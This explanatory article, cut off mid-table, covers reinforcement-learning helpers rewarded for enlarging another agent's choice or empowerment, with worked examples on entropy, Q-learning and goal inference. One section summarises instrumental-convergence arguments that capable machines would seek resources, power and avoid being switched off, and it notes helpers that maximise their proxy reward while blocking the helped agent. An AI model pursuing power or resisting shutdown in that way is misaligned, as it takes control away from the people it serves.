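# Altruistic reinforcement learning without external rewards: helping other agents by increasing their choice or empowerment

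## Helping an agent whose goal is unknown

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a program that acts in a simulated world, by giving it a number called a reward after each action. The agent learns by trial and error which behaviour brings more reward. Altruistic reinforcement learning without external rewards is a small branch of this that trains one agent to help another. The helper isn't told what the other agent wants and gets no reward when the other agent achieves it. Its reward instead measures the other agent's freedom of action, for example by how many places that agent could reach or how much difference its actions make.

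You can hold a door for a stranger without knowing where they are going. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) tests this kind of help on a small grid. One agent starts to the left of a door, and an apple lies to the right. The apple is worth a reward of 1 to that agent and nothing to anyone else. A second agent starts on the right, where there is a switch that only it can operate, and the door stays open only while it stands on the switch. The second agent can see where both agents are, whether the door is open and whether the apple is still there, but not that the apple is worth anything. The problem is to find a reward that would make it stand on the switch anyway.

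Papers call the agent being helped the "leader", "human" or "user", and the agent trained to help it the "altruistic agent" or "assistant". The terms "helped agent" and "helper" are plainer and cover all of these.

### Two agents in one environment

Franzmeyer and colleagues describe the situation as a Markov game, a standard model of several agents in the same environment. At each time step, the environment is in some state s, both agents pick an action, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂). The game is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and actions. Each agent has its own reward function, and the two functions can be unrelated. In the door grid, the state consists of the two agents' positions, the door and the apple, and each agent can step in one of four directions or stay put.

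An agent's policy, π(a | s), is its rule for acting: a probability for every action in every state. Franzmeyer and colleagues train the helped agent first, while the helper moves at random, and then freeze the helped agent's policy. This simplifies the problem a lot, since an agent that no longer learns is, for the helper, just one more moving part of the environment. (They also trained both agents from scratch at the same time on the grid, and the outcomes were the same.)

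Agents in this model value later rewards less than the next one. An agent with discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, tries to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward t steps from now. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried γ = 0.7 and γ = 0.1 for the helper. A reward three steps away keeps about a third of its value at γ = 0.7 but only a thousandth at γ = 0.1, so a helper with γ = 0.1 has almost no incentive to walk to a switch whose benefit arrives several steps later.

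Both agents on the grid learn by Q-learning, a method from around 1990. Each agent keeps a table with an entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of state and action, which estimates the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step the agent sees the reward r and the new state s′, and moves the entry a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it just got plus the discounted value of the best action now available. If γ is 0.9 and the path is clear, the entry for stepping onto the apple climbs towards 1, the entry for the step before that towards 0.9, and the one before that towards 0.81, so the apple's value spreads backwards through the table. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. In larger environments a neural network replaces the table. The update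 is the same wherever r comes from, so a programmer can replace the apple with some measure of another agent's situation and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

### Entropy and mutual information

The measures that researchers use in place of the apple come mostly from information theory. Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). If the helped agent is at a fork and goes left half the time and right half the time, its next position has an entropy of 1 bit. If it goes left nine times out of ten, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits. If a closed door leaves it only the left branch, the entropy is 0.

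Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an action A and the state S that follows, it is I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), where H(S) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of S and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once A is known. Suppose a person has two buttons and two doors, and presses each button half the time. If each button always opens its own door, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which door will open and none once the button is known, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If each button opens its own door only nine times out of ten and the other door otherwise, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If the doors open at random regardless of the button, the entropy is still 1 bit, but the mutual information is 0 because the person has no control over which door opens. Entropy rises with any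 variety in what happens next, whatever causes it, so a helper rewarded for entropy may behave differently from one rewarded for mutual information.

### The usual ways to train a helper

The most direct method is to reward the helper whenever the helped agent is rewarded. This works every time in the door grid. Franzmeyer and colleagues use it as a shared-reward baseline, since it needs a reward function that somebody has already written down, and real people don't come with one. They point out that people may struggle to express their goals fully, and that the goals may be ambiguous or even contradictory.

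A helper can also learn by imitating a good helper, which requires many recordings of good help but no written goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tried this in a Minecraft-like game in which a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. They trained a network to predict a simulated builder's moves over 10,000 episodes and then fine-tuned it on the moves of an expert human assistant. It built about 3% of the house. The expert recordings covered only nine episodes, so this is weak evidence about how well imitation could work with more recordings.

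Most work on robots that assist people has instead tried to infer the person's goal from their behaviour. The robot starts with a list of candidate goals and a probability for each. As it watches the person act, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each goal's probability by the probability that someone with that goal would have acted that way (*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) has a typical version). It then helps with whichever goals look likely. This method needs both the list of goals and a model of how goals lead to actions, and it can fail if either is wrong.

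*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example of the trouble with the model of action. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks, and the robot knows that the person wants either shape A or shape B. For A, the only sensible next move is a block at the side. For B, a block at the side and a block on top are equally good. The person wants A and puts a block at the side. A person who wanted A would do that with probability 1, and one who wanted B with probability ½, so a robot that began with belief b in A ends with belief 2b/(1 + b). If b was ¼, the new belief is only 0.4, so the robot still thinks B more likely and completes B. A block on top would also have led to B. Whenever the robot starts with less than a one-third belief in A, the person has no move that prevents the wrong shape. The paper proposes that the robot treat the move as a message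 and assume that a person who wanted B would have put a block on top, because that move makes sense only for B. The robot then learns the goal in one step, but only in a restricted class of games.

The list of candidate goals can also be wrong, and *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in simulation. A simulated person stood in the middle of a grid with a heavy block on each side, and the helper could move the blocks. When the helper considered two candidate goals and one was the true goal, the person reached it in all of 100 trials. The success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when the helper treated every cell of the grid as a possible goal. In the failures, the mistaken or unsure helper puts a block on top of the true goal. The person walks up to the block and waits, which gives the helper no new evidence, so the block stays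 there until time runs out. In a second layout, with the person in a corner behind two blocks, the success rate was still 90 to 92% with the same errors, so the harm from a bad list depends a good deal on the layout.

Guesses about an agent's goal are also least accurate early on, when help is often most useful. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) tested four models for inferring an agent's goal from the first part of its path. Their top guess was right in 6 to 14% of cases after a tenth of the path, 28 to 36% halfway along it, and only 47 to 59% at nine tenths. A robot can instead ask about the goal, if its partner can talk and knows the answer. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a kitchen robot that computes the entropy of its belief over possible dishes and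 asks a question when that entropy exceeds the penalty for interrupting.

Franzmeyer and colleagues leave goal inference out of their comparisons because inverse reinforcement learning, the usual tool for working out a reward function from behaviour, relies on expert demonstrations. In the door example, the helped agent cannot demonstrate how to fetch the apple until somebody holds the door, which the helper has not yet learned to do.

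In an assistance game, working out the person's goal is part of the robot's task. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, R(s, a₁, a₂; θ), where θ is the goal. Only the person sees θ, but both know the prior probability of each θ. Because they share the reward, the robot gains by learning the goal and the person gains by teaching it to the robot, even when teaching is a slower way to do the job. For example, making coffee efficiently in front of a robot is a poor way to show it where the spare coffee is. To play optimally, the robot has to plan over all the beliefs it might come to hold, which is computationally intractable in general.

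For years this kept assistance games very small, with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues studied a building task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the shared reward, built almost nothing, probably because even sensible guesses about a hidden blueprint are often wrong and reduce the reward. Their method trains a network to predict the blueprint and the person's next move, then uses those predictions to plan. The assistant built about 26% of the house and saved a simulated builder about 65 of 245 actions. Human participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human.

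That result somewhat weakens the claim that there are too many possible goals to infer the right one. But it relied on a dataset of houses to draw goals from and a model of human builders based on recordings of real people. When both are available, inferring the goal is probably better. Helping without inferring a goal is useful when no such dataset exists or when a wrong guess would do serious harm.

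### What "without external rewards" means

The phrase "without external rewards" is a little misleading, because the helper does have a reward. The designer computes it from the helped agent's situation, without reference to any task. On the grid, the helper records how the environment changes from step to step, uses this to estimate where the helped agent is likely to be some steps later, and gets a reward for the variety it finds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) calls this "intrinsically motivated" assistance and compares it to a parent who equips a child to make its own decisions rather than picking the best outcome for it. The helper still needs to know how the other agent moves or what its actions bring about, but not why it acts.

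Franzmeyer and colleagues measure a helper's success by the task reward that the helped agent collects, which on the grid depends on whether it got the apple. The helper never receives this score, so it can do very well by its own reward while the helped agent collects no task reward, and nothing in its training will correct this.

### The other "altruistic" agents

A larger body of research also uses "altruistic" for agents in social dilemmas, where what benefits each individual harms the group. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, study a game called Cleanup. Five players earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted aquifer, which earns nothing. In addition to its own apple reward, each player gets a term that depends on the other players' rewards, and an evolutionary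 process tunes that term. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reduces altruism to a single weight on other agents' rewards: 0 for an agent that ignores them, 1 for one that values them as much as its own, and −1 for one that is equally motivated to do harm.

A helper that holds a door open for another agent has no reward of its own to give up, so it faces no dilemma. Unlike players in Cleanup, who all want apples, it doesn't know what the other agent wants. The titles of two related papers blur this difference. The agents in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) each have a reward, though they see only their own. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), an agent judges how another is doing by applying its own reward model to the other's situation. This recovers the other's reward when the two want the same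 things, but otherwise it judges the other by the wrong goals.

### Three candidates for the reward

Researchers have proposed rewarding the helper for increasing one of three quantities. Franzmeyer and colleagues propose choice, which is the number or variety of states that the helped agent may come to occupy. Empowerment is the mutual information that the helped agent can create between its actions and what follows, so it measures control rather than variety. Du and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that operates four doors for a person heading to C. If the robot guesses the person's goal, it may open B by mistake. If it tries to raise the person's empowerment, it opens both B and C. It leaves A closed because that door is too small for the person, and D because it leads to the same place as C. Goal-reaching ability is how well the helped agent could do across all the goals it might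 have.

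## Why more options might help, and when they do not

It makes sense to reward a helper for increasing another agent's options only if options are useful whatever that agent wants. The reason to think they are comes from a worry that very capable machines would compete with people for resources. Between 2008 and 2012, Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that such machines would pursue some of the same subgoals even if their final goals were quite different. A machine that makes paperclips and one that looks for a cure for cancer can both use more computers and raw material, and both will fail if somebody switches them off. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence, because the subgoals are instruments for reaching almost any final goal.

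Franzmeyer and colleagues argue that agents with different goals share useful subgoals. They speculate that one of the most general is to keep many future states within reach, since a destroyed agent can't reach any, and resources matter when they allow actions that lead to new states. They conclude that a helper that knows nothing about the other agent's goal has the best chance of being useful if it enlarges the set of states that agent can reach, but they concede that this isn't guaranteed to help in the worst case.

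The argument for helping agents by giving them more options requires weaker assumptions than the worry about power-seeking. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that many agents would pursue power from the much stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people sometimes pursue money, for example, but few would do anything to get it. The argument for helping depends on neither claim and assumes only that options are useful, which they can be even to a person who would never have made the effort to get them.

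### A theorem about keeping options open

The main theoretical support comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* examines which actions are best under many different reward functions for a single agent in a Markov decision process (a Markov game with one player). In the main example, the agent stands at a junction. Left leads to a pair of rooms, but the agent can stay in only one of them and must step straight back out of the other. Right leads to a similar pair where the agent can stay in either room. Everything the agent could do on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right, where it can also stay in the second room.

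The proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes left the better action, exchanging the reward of each state on the left with that of its counterpart on the right makes right the better action. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so those that favour left can't be the majority. In some pairs, both reward functions favour right. Suppose the left room that the agent can't stay in is worth 1 and its counterpart on the right is worth 0.9. Unless the agent is extremely short-sighted, it should go right and collect 0.9 at every step instead of 1 at every second step. It should still go right if the two rewards are swapped.

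If the futures open to an agent after action a contain a copy of the futures open to it after action a′, then a is optimal for at least as many reward functions as a′. A "future" here records how much discounted time the agent spends in each state under some policy. The copy has to match exactly after certain pairs of states are swapped. The agent must also be able to enter either set of states only by taking a or a′, or an equivalent action, in the state where it chooses between them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these symmetries are hard to satisfy. They also prove a more widely applicable theorem for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, based on comparing the places where an agent can end up. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of other outcomes, so staying alive is optimal for most reward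 functions.

Here, "most" is measured over all the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states, with each way counted equally. The theorem guarantees only that the action with more options does better than the alternative in at least as many of these assignments as it does worse. The difference could be small or zero. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that there is "a high chance" that choice works as a useful subgoal, which is more than the theorem supports.

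Having more states isn't enough to satisfy the theorem either. Suppose one action leads down a one-way corridor of ten cells, where the agent can stop only at the far end, and another leads to a fork with two dead ends. The corridor has more states, but the fork has two of the three places where the agent can stop. If the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each stopping place is equally likely to be the best, so for an agent that maximizes long-run reward, the fork is the better choice in two out of three cases.

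The theorem is about which action an agent should choose for itself, but a helper needs to know how much better off the other agent would be in one state than in another. Turner and colleagues' measure of power is closer to this. A state's power is roughly the reward per step that a perfect agent could get from there on, averaged over reward functions. If the agent can move to any of k states and stay there, and each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, its power is k/(k + 1). That is 0.5 with one state, 0.67 with two, 0.83 with five and 0.95 with twenty. Going from one state to two adds more power than going from five to twenty, so a reward that counts states overvalues the later ones.

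More power isn't always what the agent needs, even on average. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment where one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The action that leads to less power is still optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because going to the higher-power state is usually a detour.

### Resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, argue that resources are useful to an agent. Their model divides the world into regions. At each step the agent splits its resources among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it puts there. These actions can use up resources or produce new ones. Each region's final state gets a score. The agent's utility is the sum of these scores, and it follows the plan that maximizes it.

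Now suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region but could have a "cheap lunch" there, meaning a series of actions that may need some resources to start with, never leaves the agent with fewer, and at some point yields new ones. The paper's example is solar panels, which return the energy that went into making them. Let u be the value of the best outcome the agent can get elsewhere without this region. If the new resources make possible a plan worth more than u, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. If the agent does care about the region, but by at most Δu, the same holds whenever the plan is worth more than u + Δu.

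In a toy version of the result, each region is a row of m bits, and the agent wants every bit to be 1 except in one region that it is indifferent to. It can burn a bit, which ruins that bit and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to flip a bit. If the other regions start with a total of at least m zeros, every optimal plan burns all, or all but one, of the bits in the region the agent is indifferent to.

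Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that extra resources never hurt an agent, because they only add to what it can do. This supports helping other agents by giving them resources, which Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried in an experiment. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent foresees every consequence of its actions, which they accept is unrealistic. The resources also have to come from somewhere, and anyone who lived in a region burned to obtain them would be worse off.

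### One goal out of twenty

Both results compare what an agent can do under a wide range of goals, but the agent being helped has one goal. Suppose it wants to reach one particular state out of 20, and as far as the helper knows, each is equally likely to be the goal. The agent can currently reach 10 of them. The helper can take an action that makes 5 more reachable but makes 1 of the original 10 unreachable. The agent can then reach 14 states, so the chance that it can reach its goal rises from 50% to 70%. The action has a 25% chance of making the goal reachable, a 5% chance of making it unreachable, and a 70% chance of making no difference, so a helper that knows nothing else should take it.

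If the agent's goal is the closed state, however, the agent goes from certain success to certain failure even though the helper's reward rises. Among 1,000 people with different goals, about 250 would gain and 50 would lose, which might be acceptable. But one person who wants the closed state on all 1,000 days would lose every time, with no gains to offset the losses.

The average gain also depends on the goals being equally likely. Suppose the closed state is the goal with probability p, and the other 19 states share the rest equally. The five newly opened states then have a total probability of 5(1 − p)/19. When p is above 5/24, or about 21%, this total is less than p, so the action does harm on average even though the count still rises by 4. A helper would often have evidence that p is that high. For example, someone who has walked up to a door and is reaching for the handle is much more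 than 21% likely to want to go through it. In one grid that Franzmeyer and colleagues tested, some helpers did block the only way to the apple.

A measure of power based on goals instead of states can still rise when a person becomes less able to get what they want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) computes a person's power from how likely they are to attain each possible goal. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. One of the paper's axioms requires power to rise when some of this likelihood moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. For example, power rises if the chances of attaining two goals change from 60% and 40% to 80% and 20%, even though a person who wants the second goal is now half as likely to attain it.

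### Agents that choose badly

If the helper only adds options, a perfect planner acting alone can't be worse off, because the best of a larger set is at least as good as the best of a smaller one. Franzmeyer and colleagues instead assume that the helped agent is Boltzmann-rational, which means that it is more likely to pick better actions but doesn't always pick the best one. In the usual formula, the probability of an action with value v is proportional to e^(βv), where a higher β means a more reliable agent.

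With this formula, extra options can do harm. If the agent has one action worth 1 and one useless action worth 0, it picks the good action 73% of the time at β = 1. After the helper adds five more useless actions, this falls to 31%. At β = 5, it falls only from 99% to 96%. So a helper can safely add options if the other agent is good at choosing, which people often aren't.

An agent may also not know how to use the options it has. Turner and colleagues point out that everyone is able to pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win the lottery. In their example, an agent can go left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, there are an astronomical number of actions. Two of them each lead to a different special end state, and all the others lead to a third. A perfect agent therefore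 has more options on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error will practically never find the two special actions, so it effectively has two outcomes on the left and only one on the right. A helper that counted every possible end state would still send this agent right.

### Counting options in economics

Economists have debated a similar question about people choosing from menus. In standard theory, a menu is worth as much as its best item. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, points out that under this theory, a shopper who lost every option except the one they were going to choose anyway would count as exactly as well off as before. He doubts that freedom is worth so little. A helper can't apply the standard theory anyway, because the helper doesn't know which item is best.

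Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, rank menus by freedom alone, using three axioms:

- Any two menus with a single item offer the same freedom.
- A menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone.
- Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more.

Only ranking menus by their number of items satisfies all three conditions. The menus {a} and {b} rank equally, so after adding c to both, {a, c} and {b, c} rank equally. In the same way, {b, c} ranks equally with {b, d}. Repeating this step shows that all menus of two items rank equally, then all menus of three, and so on. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting the options a "naive principle".

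Sen's idea of freedom conflicts with this. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) reports his definition of capabilities as the real freedoms people have to achieve what they value and have reason to value. By that standard, ten terrible jobs offer less freedom than two good ones. The axiom about adding the same item also looks doubtful when items are similar, since a red car adds much less to a menu that already has a blue car than to one that has only a train ticket.

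Foster writes of the "profound arbitrariness" of counting. Under a safer rule, one menu offers more freedom than another only if it contains everything in the other and more. But this rule often can't rank two menus. In the example with 20 goals, it can't rank the helper's action because the new set of 14 states lacks one of the old 10. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves the related result that no subgoal that is useful across goals in this way can rank all the options an agent might face. A numerical reward always produces a ranking, so it must sometimes rank options whose order depends on the goal.

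Foster describes an approach that values a menu by how well a person could do from it under each of the preferences they might turn out to have. If every possible preference is equally likely, this can reduce to counting options, and this is the one situation where counting is right. The helper with 20 equally likely goals is in this situation, since the agent's chance of success is the number of open states divided by 20. Counting becomes worse the more the helper could know about the goal.

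In the door grid, all these views favour opening the door, for different reasons. Under Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, the helper should open it because there are more cells on the other side, and the apple's cell counts no more than any other. In standard theory, only the apple matters. Sen would presumably give some credit for the extra cells but object to a reward that treats the apple's cell like an empty one. If a second switch opened a larger, empty room, a helper that counts cells and could hold only one door open would choose the empty room. The count also depends on how the designer draws the grid. If the designer halves the width and length of the cells in one room, that room has four times as many cells, and the helper gets a larger reward for opening it although nothing in the room has changed.

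## Three measures of another agent's choice

To train a helper to increase another agent's options, a programmer needs an exact way to measure them. Franzmeyer and colleagues propose three measures. Discrete choice is the number of states that the helped agent can reach in n steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the agent's state after n steps, so it also depends on how likely each state is. Immediate choice is the entropy of the agent's next action. It takes less computation than entropic choice and can be used in its place, but it is a poor substitute in some situations.

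### Discrete choice

Let π be the helped agent's policy, s the current state and Sₙ the state n steps from now. The number n is the look-ahead horizon. Sₙ is random because the agent picks its actions at random, with the probabilities that π gives them. Discrete choice is the number of values Sₙ can take:

DCₙ(s) = |{s′ : P(Sₙ = s′ | s, π) > 0}|

On an open grid where the agent can step in four directions or stay put, it can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 25 in three. The formula counts the states the agent can be in after exactly n steps, so if the agent couldn't stay put, the count would be only 4 cells after one step and 9 after two.

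The formula also counts only the states the agent might reach under its own policy, which could be fewer than the states it is able to reach. The measure therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the helped agent is Boltzmann-rational. Such an agent gives every action some probability, even a bad one, so it might reach any state it is able to reach. The measure would fail for an agent that always took the best action. If nothing else in the environment were random, that agent would end up in exactly one state after n steps. Discrete choice would then be 1 whether the door was open or closed, and the helper would have no reason to stand on the switch. Franzmeyer and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable, partly because policies with some randomness tend to be more robust.

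Discrete choice is easy to understand but hard to estimate, because a state the agent reaches once in a million tries adds as much to the count as one it reaches every time. If an agent has a 1% chance of leaving a room, an observer who watches it 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it leave, and would then estimate its discrete choice as 1 instead of 2. The count is also useless in a continuous space, where no two positions match exactly. A thousand recorded positions would give a count of 1,000 in a large room or a small one.

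### Entropic choice

Entropic choice replaces the count with an entropy:

ECₙ(s) = H(Sₙ | s, π) = −Σ P(Sₙ = s′ | s, π) log₂ P(Sₙ = s′ | s, π)

The sum runs over all states s′ that the agent might be in after n steps. In the room that the agent leaves 1% of the time, entropic choice is 0.08 bits. An observer who never sees the agent leave would estimate 0, which is a much smaller error than getting the count wrong by half. A programmer can also estimate entropy in a continuous space from a sample of outcomes.

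Entropic choice can never be more than the logarithm of discrete choice. To see why, suppose the agent can reach k states and write p for the probability of each. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p), with each state weighted by its p. The logarithm curve bends downwards, so an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The average of 1/p is Σ p × (1/p), which is 1 for each of the k states, or k in total. Therefore

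ECₙ(s) ≤ log₂ DCₙ(s),

and the two sides are equal only when all k states are equally likely. Take the agent on the open grid again and let it choose among its five actions with equal probability. After one step the five cells are equally likely, and both sides are 2.32 bits. After two steps it can be in 13 cells, and log₂ 13 is 3.70. But it is back where it started in 5 of the 25 possible pairs of moves, and it reaches each of the four farthest cells in only 1 of the 25. The entropy is 3.54 bits.

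Entropic choice gives only a lower bound on the number of states an agent can reach. An agent with 3 bits of entropic choice must have at least 8 reachable states, but an agent with little entropic choice may have many more. Suppose an agent can reach 1,000 states and goes to one of them 99% of the time, with the remaining 1% spread evenly over the others. Its entropic choice is 0.18 bits. An agent that can reach only two states, and goes to each half the time, has 1 bit. A helper trained on entropic choice would therefore prefer the second agent's situation to the first's. Discrete choice doesn't have this problem, because it depends on how many states an agent can reach and not on how often it goes to each.

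The logarithm also changes how a helper ranks plans over time. Suppose one plan leaves the agent with 1 reachable state now and 9 later, and another leaves it with 4 at both times. Without discounting, a helper that counts states prefers the first plan, by 10 to 8. If the states are equally likely, a helper that adds up entropies prefers the second, by 4 bits to 3.17. The logarithm gives more weight to an agent's first few options, which is probably an improvement, since Turner and colleagues' measure of power also rises most with the first few. But going from five equally likely states to twenty still adds 2 bits, twice as much as going from one to two. So entropy also overvalues options beyond the first few, though far less than counting does.

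### Immediate choice

Both measures require some way to predict where the helped agent will be n steps later. Immediate choice avoids this by using only the probabilities of the agent's next action:

IC(s) = H(π(· | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log₂ π(a | s)

This time the sum runs over the agent's actions a. The result equals entropic choice under three conditions:

- The horizon is one step.
- Each action leads to one certain state.
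- No two actions lead to the same state.

If all three hold, only one action a leads from s to a given next state s′. The probability of reaching s′ is then the probability of taking a, P(S₁ = s′ | s, π) = π(a | s), so the two entropies are equal.

The last condition fails easily. Consider an agent that chooses with equal probability among five actions, stepping in one of four directions or staying, and that stays where it is if a wall blocks its move. In open space, its next position has five equally likely values and an entropy of 2.32 bits. In a dead end, walls block three of the four moves, so the agent stays in place with probability 4/5 and gets out with probability 1/5. The entropy of its next position is then only 0.72 bits, but its immediate choice is still 2.32 bits because it still chooses evenly among five actions.

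| Where the agent stands | States it can reach in one step | Entropy of next state (bits) | Entropy of next action (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 5 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Beside one wall | 4 | 1.92 | 2.32 |
| Corridor or corner | 3 | 1.37 | 2.32 |
| Dead end | 2 | 0.72 | 2.32 |
| Walls on all four sides | 1 | 0 | 2.32 |

A helper trained on immediate choice would gain nothing by freeing this agent.

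Real agents prefer some actions to others, so they don't choose evenly, but this can make the problem worse. If a Boltzmann-rational agent has walls on all four sides, every action has the same result and so the same value, which makes the agent choose evenly and puts its immediate choice at the maximum. If the walls are removed and an apple that will vanish after this step is placed beside the agent, stepping onto the apple is worth 1 and each of the other four actions is worth 0. At β = 5 the agent takes the apple 97% of the time and its immediate choice falls to 0.23 bits, so a helper that maximized only immediate choice would put the walls back.

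Franzmeyer and colleagues state that their grid meets the conditions for immediate choice. This is correct if the agent can't choose to move into a wall. The agent in the dead end would then have two actions, leaving and staying, and if it chose between them with equal probability, both entropies would be 1 bit. If the agent can choose to move into a wall, and stays in place when it does, the claim is wrong for every cell beside a wall.

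The other two conditions can fail as well. On ice, an agent that always tries to go right may be equally likely to slide into either of two cells. The entropy of its next state is then 1 bit, while the entropy of its action is 0. Action entropy is arguably the better measure here, because the agent has no control over the slide. The slide would not add to its empowerment either. With a horizon of one step, an agent in the middle of a closed room of nine cells has five possible next states, as many as an agent in an open field. A door two cells away makes no difference to immediate choice unless it changes how the agent acts.

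Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions often don't hold in realistic environments. They use immediate choice because it takes little computation and worked well in some of their experiments.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice reward as simpler to compute than empowerment because it depends on the other agent's states and not on its actions. This is true of discrete and entropic choice, but immediate choice depends only on that agent's action probabilities.

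### What the helper maximises

Whichever measure the programmer picks, call it C. The helper gets C(sₜ) as its reward at each time step t and looks for the policy that maximises

E[C(s₀) + γC(s₁) + γ²C(s₂) + …],

where γ is the helper's own discount factor and E stands for the expected value. Franzmeyer and colleagues print the sum without the E, but both agents may act at random, so the same policy can produce different sums and the helper can only maximise the average. Yang and colleagues write out the expected value in their version, which has empowerment in place of C. In practice the sum stops when an episode ends, after 50 steps in their case.

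The horizon n sets how far ahead the helper looks when it calculates a single reward, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight it gives to later rewards. With n = 1, for example, the helper gets no immediate reward for opening a door at the far end of a room. But if the helped agent tends to wander through the door and has more next states on the other side, the helper will get higher rewards once the agent is there. If γ is high enough, the helper can learn to open the door for those later rewards.

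### Removing the helper's own movements

The definitions so far treat the helped agent as if it were alone. With two agents, the state of the environment includes both of their positions, so the helper can easily raise the other agent's measured choice without helping it.

Suppose the helped agent stands still while the helper moves at random to one of four cells. The environment will be in one of four equally likely states, so its entropy is 2 bits, even though the helped agent has gained nothing. A helper rewarded for this entropy could score well by moving around, and would have less reason to stand still on a switch.

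Franzmeyer and colleagues solve this by conditioning the entropy on the helper's own actions. If B₀, …, Bₙ₋₁ are the actions that the helper takes over the next n steps, entropic choice becomes

ECₙ(s) = H(Sₙ | B₀, …, Bₙ₋₁, s, π).

This is the uncertainty about the state that remains once the helper's actions are known. In the example, the helper's action determines which of the four cells it moves to, and the helped agent does not move, so the entropy is 0. The identity H(S | B) = H(S, B) − H(B) gives the same result, because the joint entropy of the state and the helper's action is 2 bits and so is the entropy of the action alone. The earlier bound still holds if discrete choice is also conditioned on the helper's actions, by counting the possible states separately for each sequence of those actions. In the example, this reduces the count from 4 to 1.

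Even if the helper's position is left out of the state, the entropy of the helped agent's next position can still count the helper's randomness as the helped agent's choice. Suppose the helped agent always tries to walk through a door, and the helper tosses a coin to decide whether to hold it open. The helped agent's next position has an entropy of 1 bit, all of which comes from the coin. Conditioned on whether the helper holds the door open, the entropy is 0.

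A helper still scores higher for holding the door when the entropy is conditioned on its actions. Suppose now that the helped agent goes through an open door half the time and otherwise stays put. Its next position has an entropy of 1 bit when the door is open and 0 bits when it is closed. Conditional entropy averages these values over the helper's actions, so a helper that holds the door half the time scores 0.5 bits, and one that always holds it scores the maximum of 1 bit.

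The correction is complete only when the helper's actions are deterministic. If a single action, such as driving onto ice, could leave the helper in any of four cells, knowing the action wouldn't tell the observer where the helper will end up, and the correction would not remove the 2 bits. An environment designer can rule this out on a grid, but for a real robot it would be safer to condition on the helper's position as well.

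Immediate choice needs no correction because both agents act at the same time. The helped agent picks its action without seeing the helper's current one, so knowing the helper's action doesn't help an observer predict what the helped agent will do next.

### Estimating choice by watching

On a small grid, the helper can learn all it needs by counting how often the helped agent moves from each state to each other state, keeping separate counts for each of its own positions. For each position, it divides each count by the total for the starting state to get a transition matrix T, with a row for each starting state and a column for each next state. In Tⁿ, the row for the current state gives the probability of each state n steps later. Discrete choice is the number of entries in that row above zero, and entropic choice is the row's entropy.

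A corridor of three cells is enough to show how this works. There is a door between cells 2 and 3, which is open only while the helper stands on a switch elsewhere. The helped agent steps left, steps right or stays, each with probability 1/3, and stays in place when something blocks it. After enough observation, the helper has these two matrices:

| Helped agent starts in | Next cell is 1, 2, 3 (helper off the switch) | Next cell is 1, 2, 3 (helper on the switch) |
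|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
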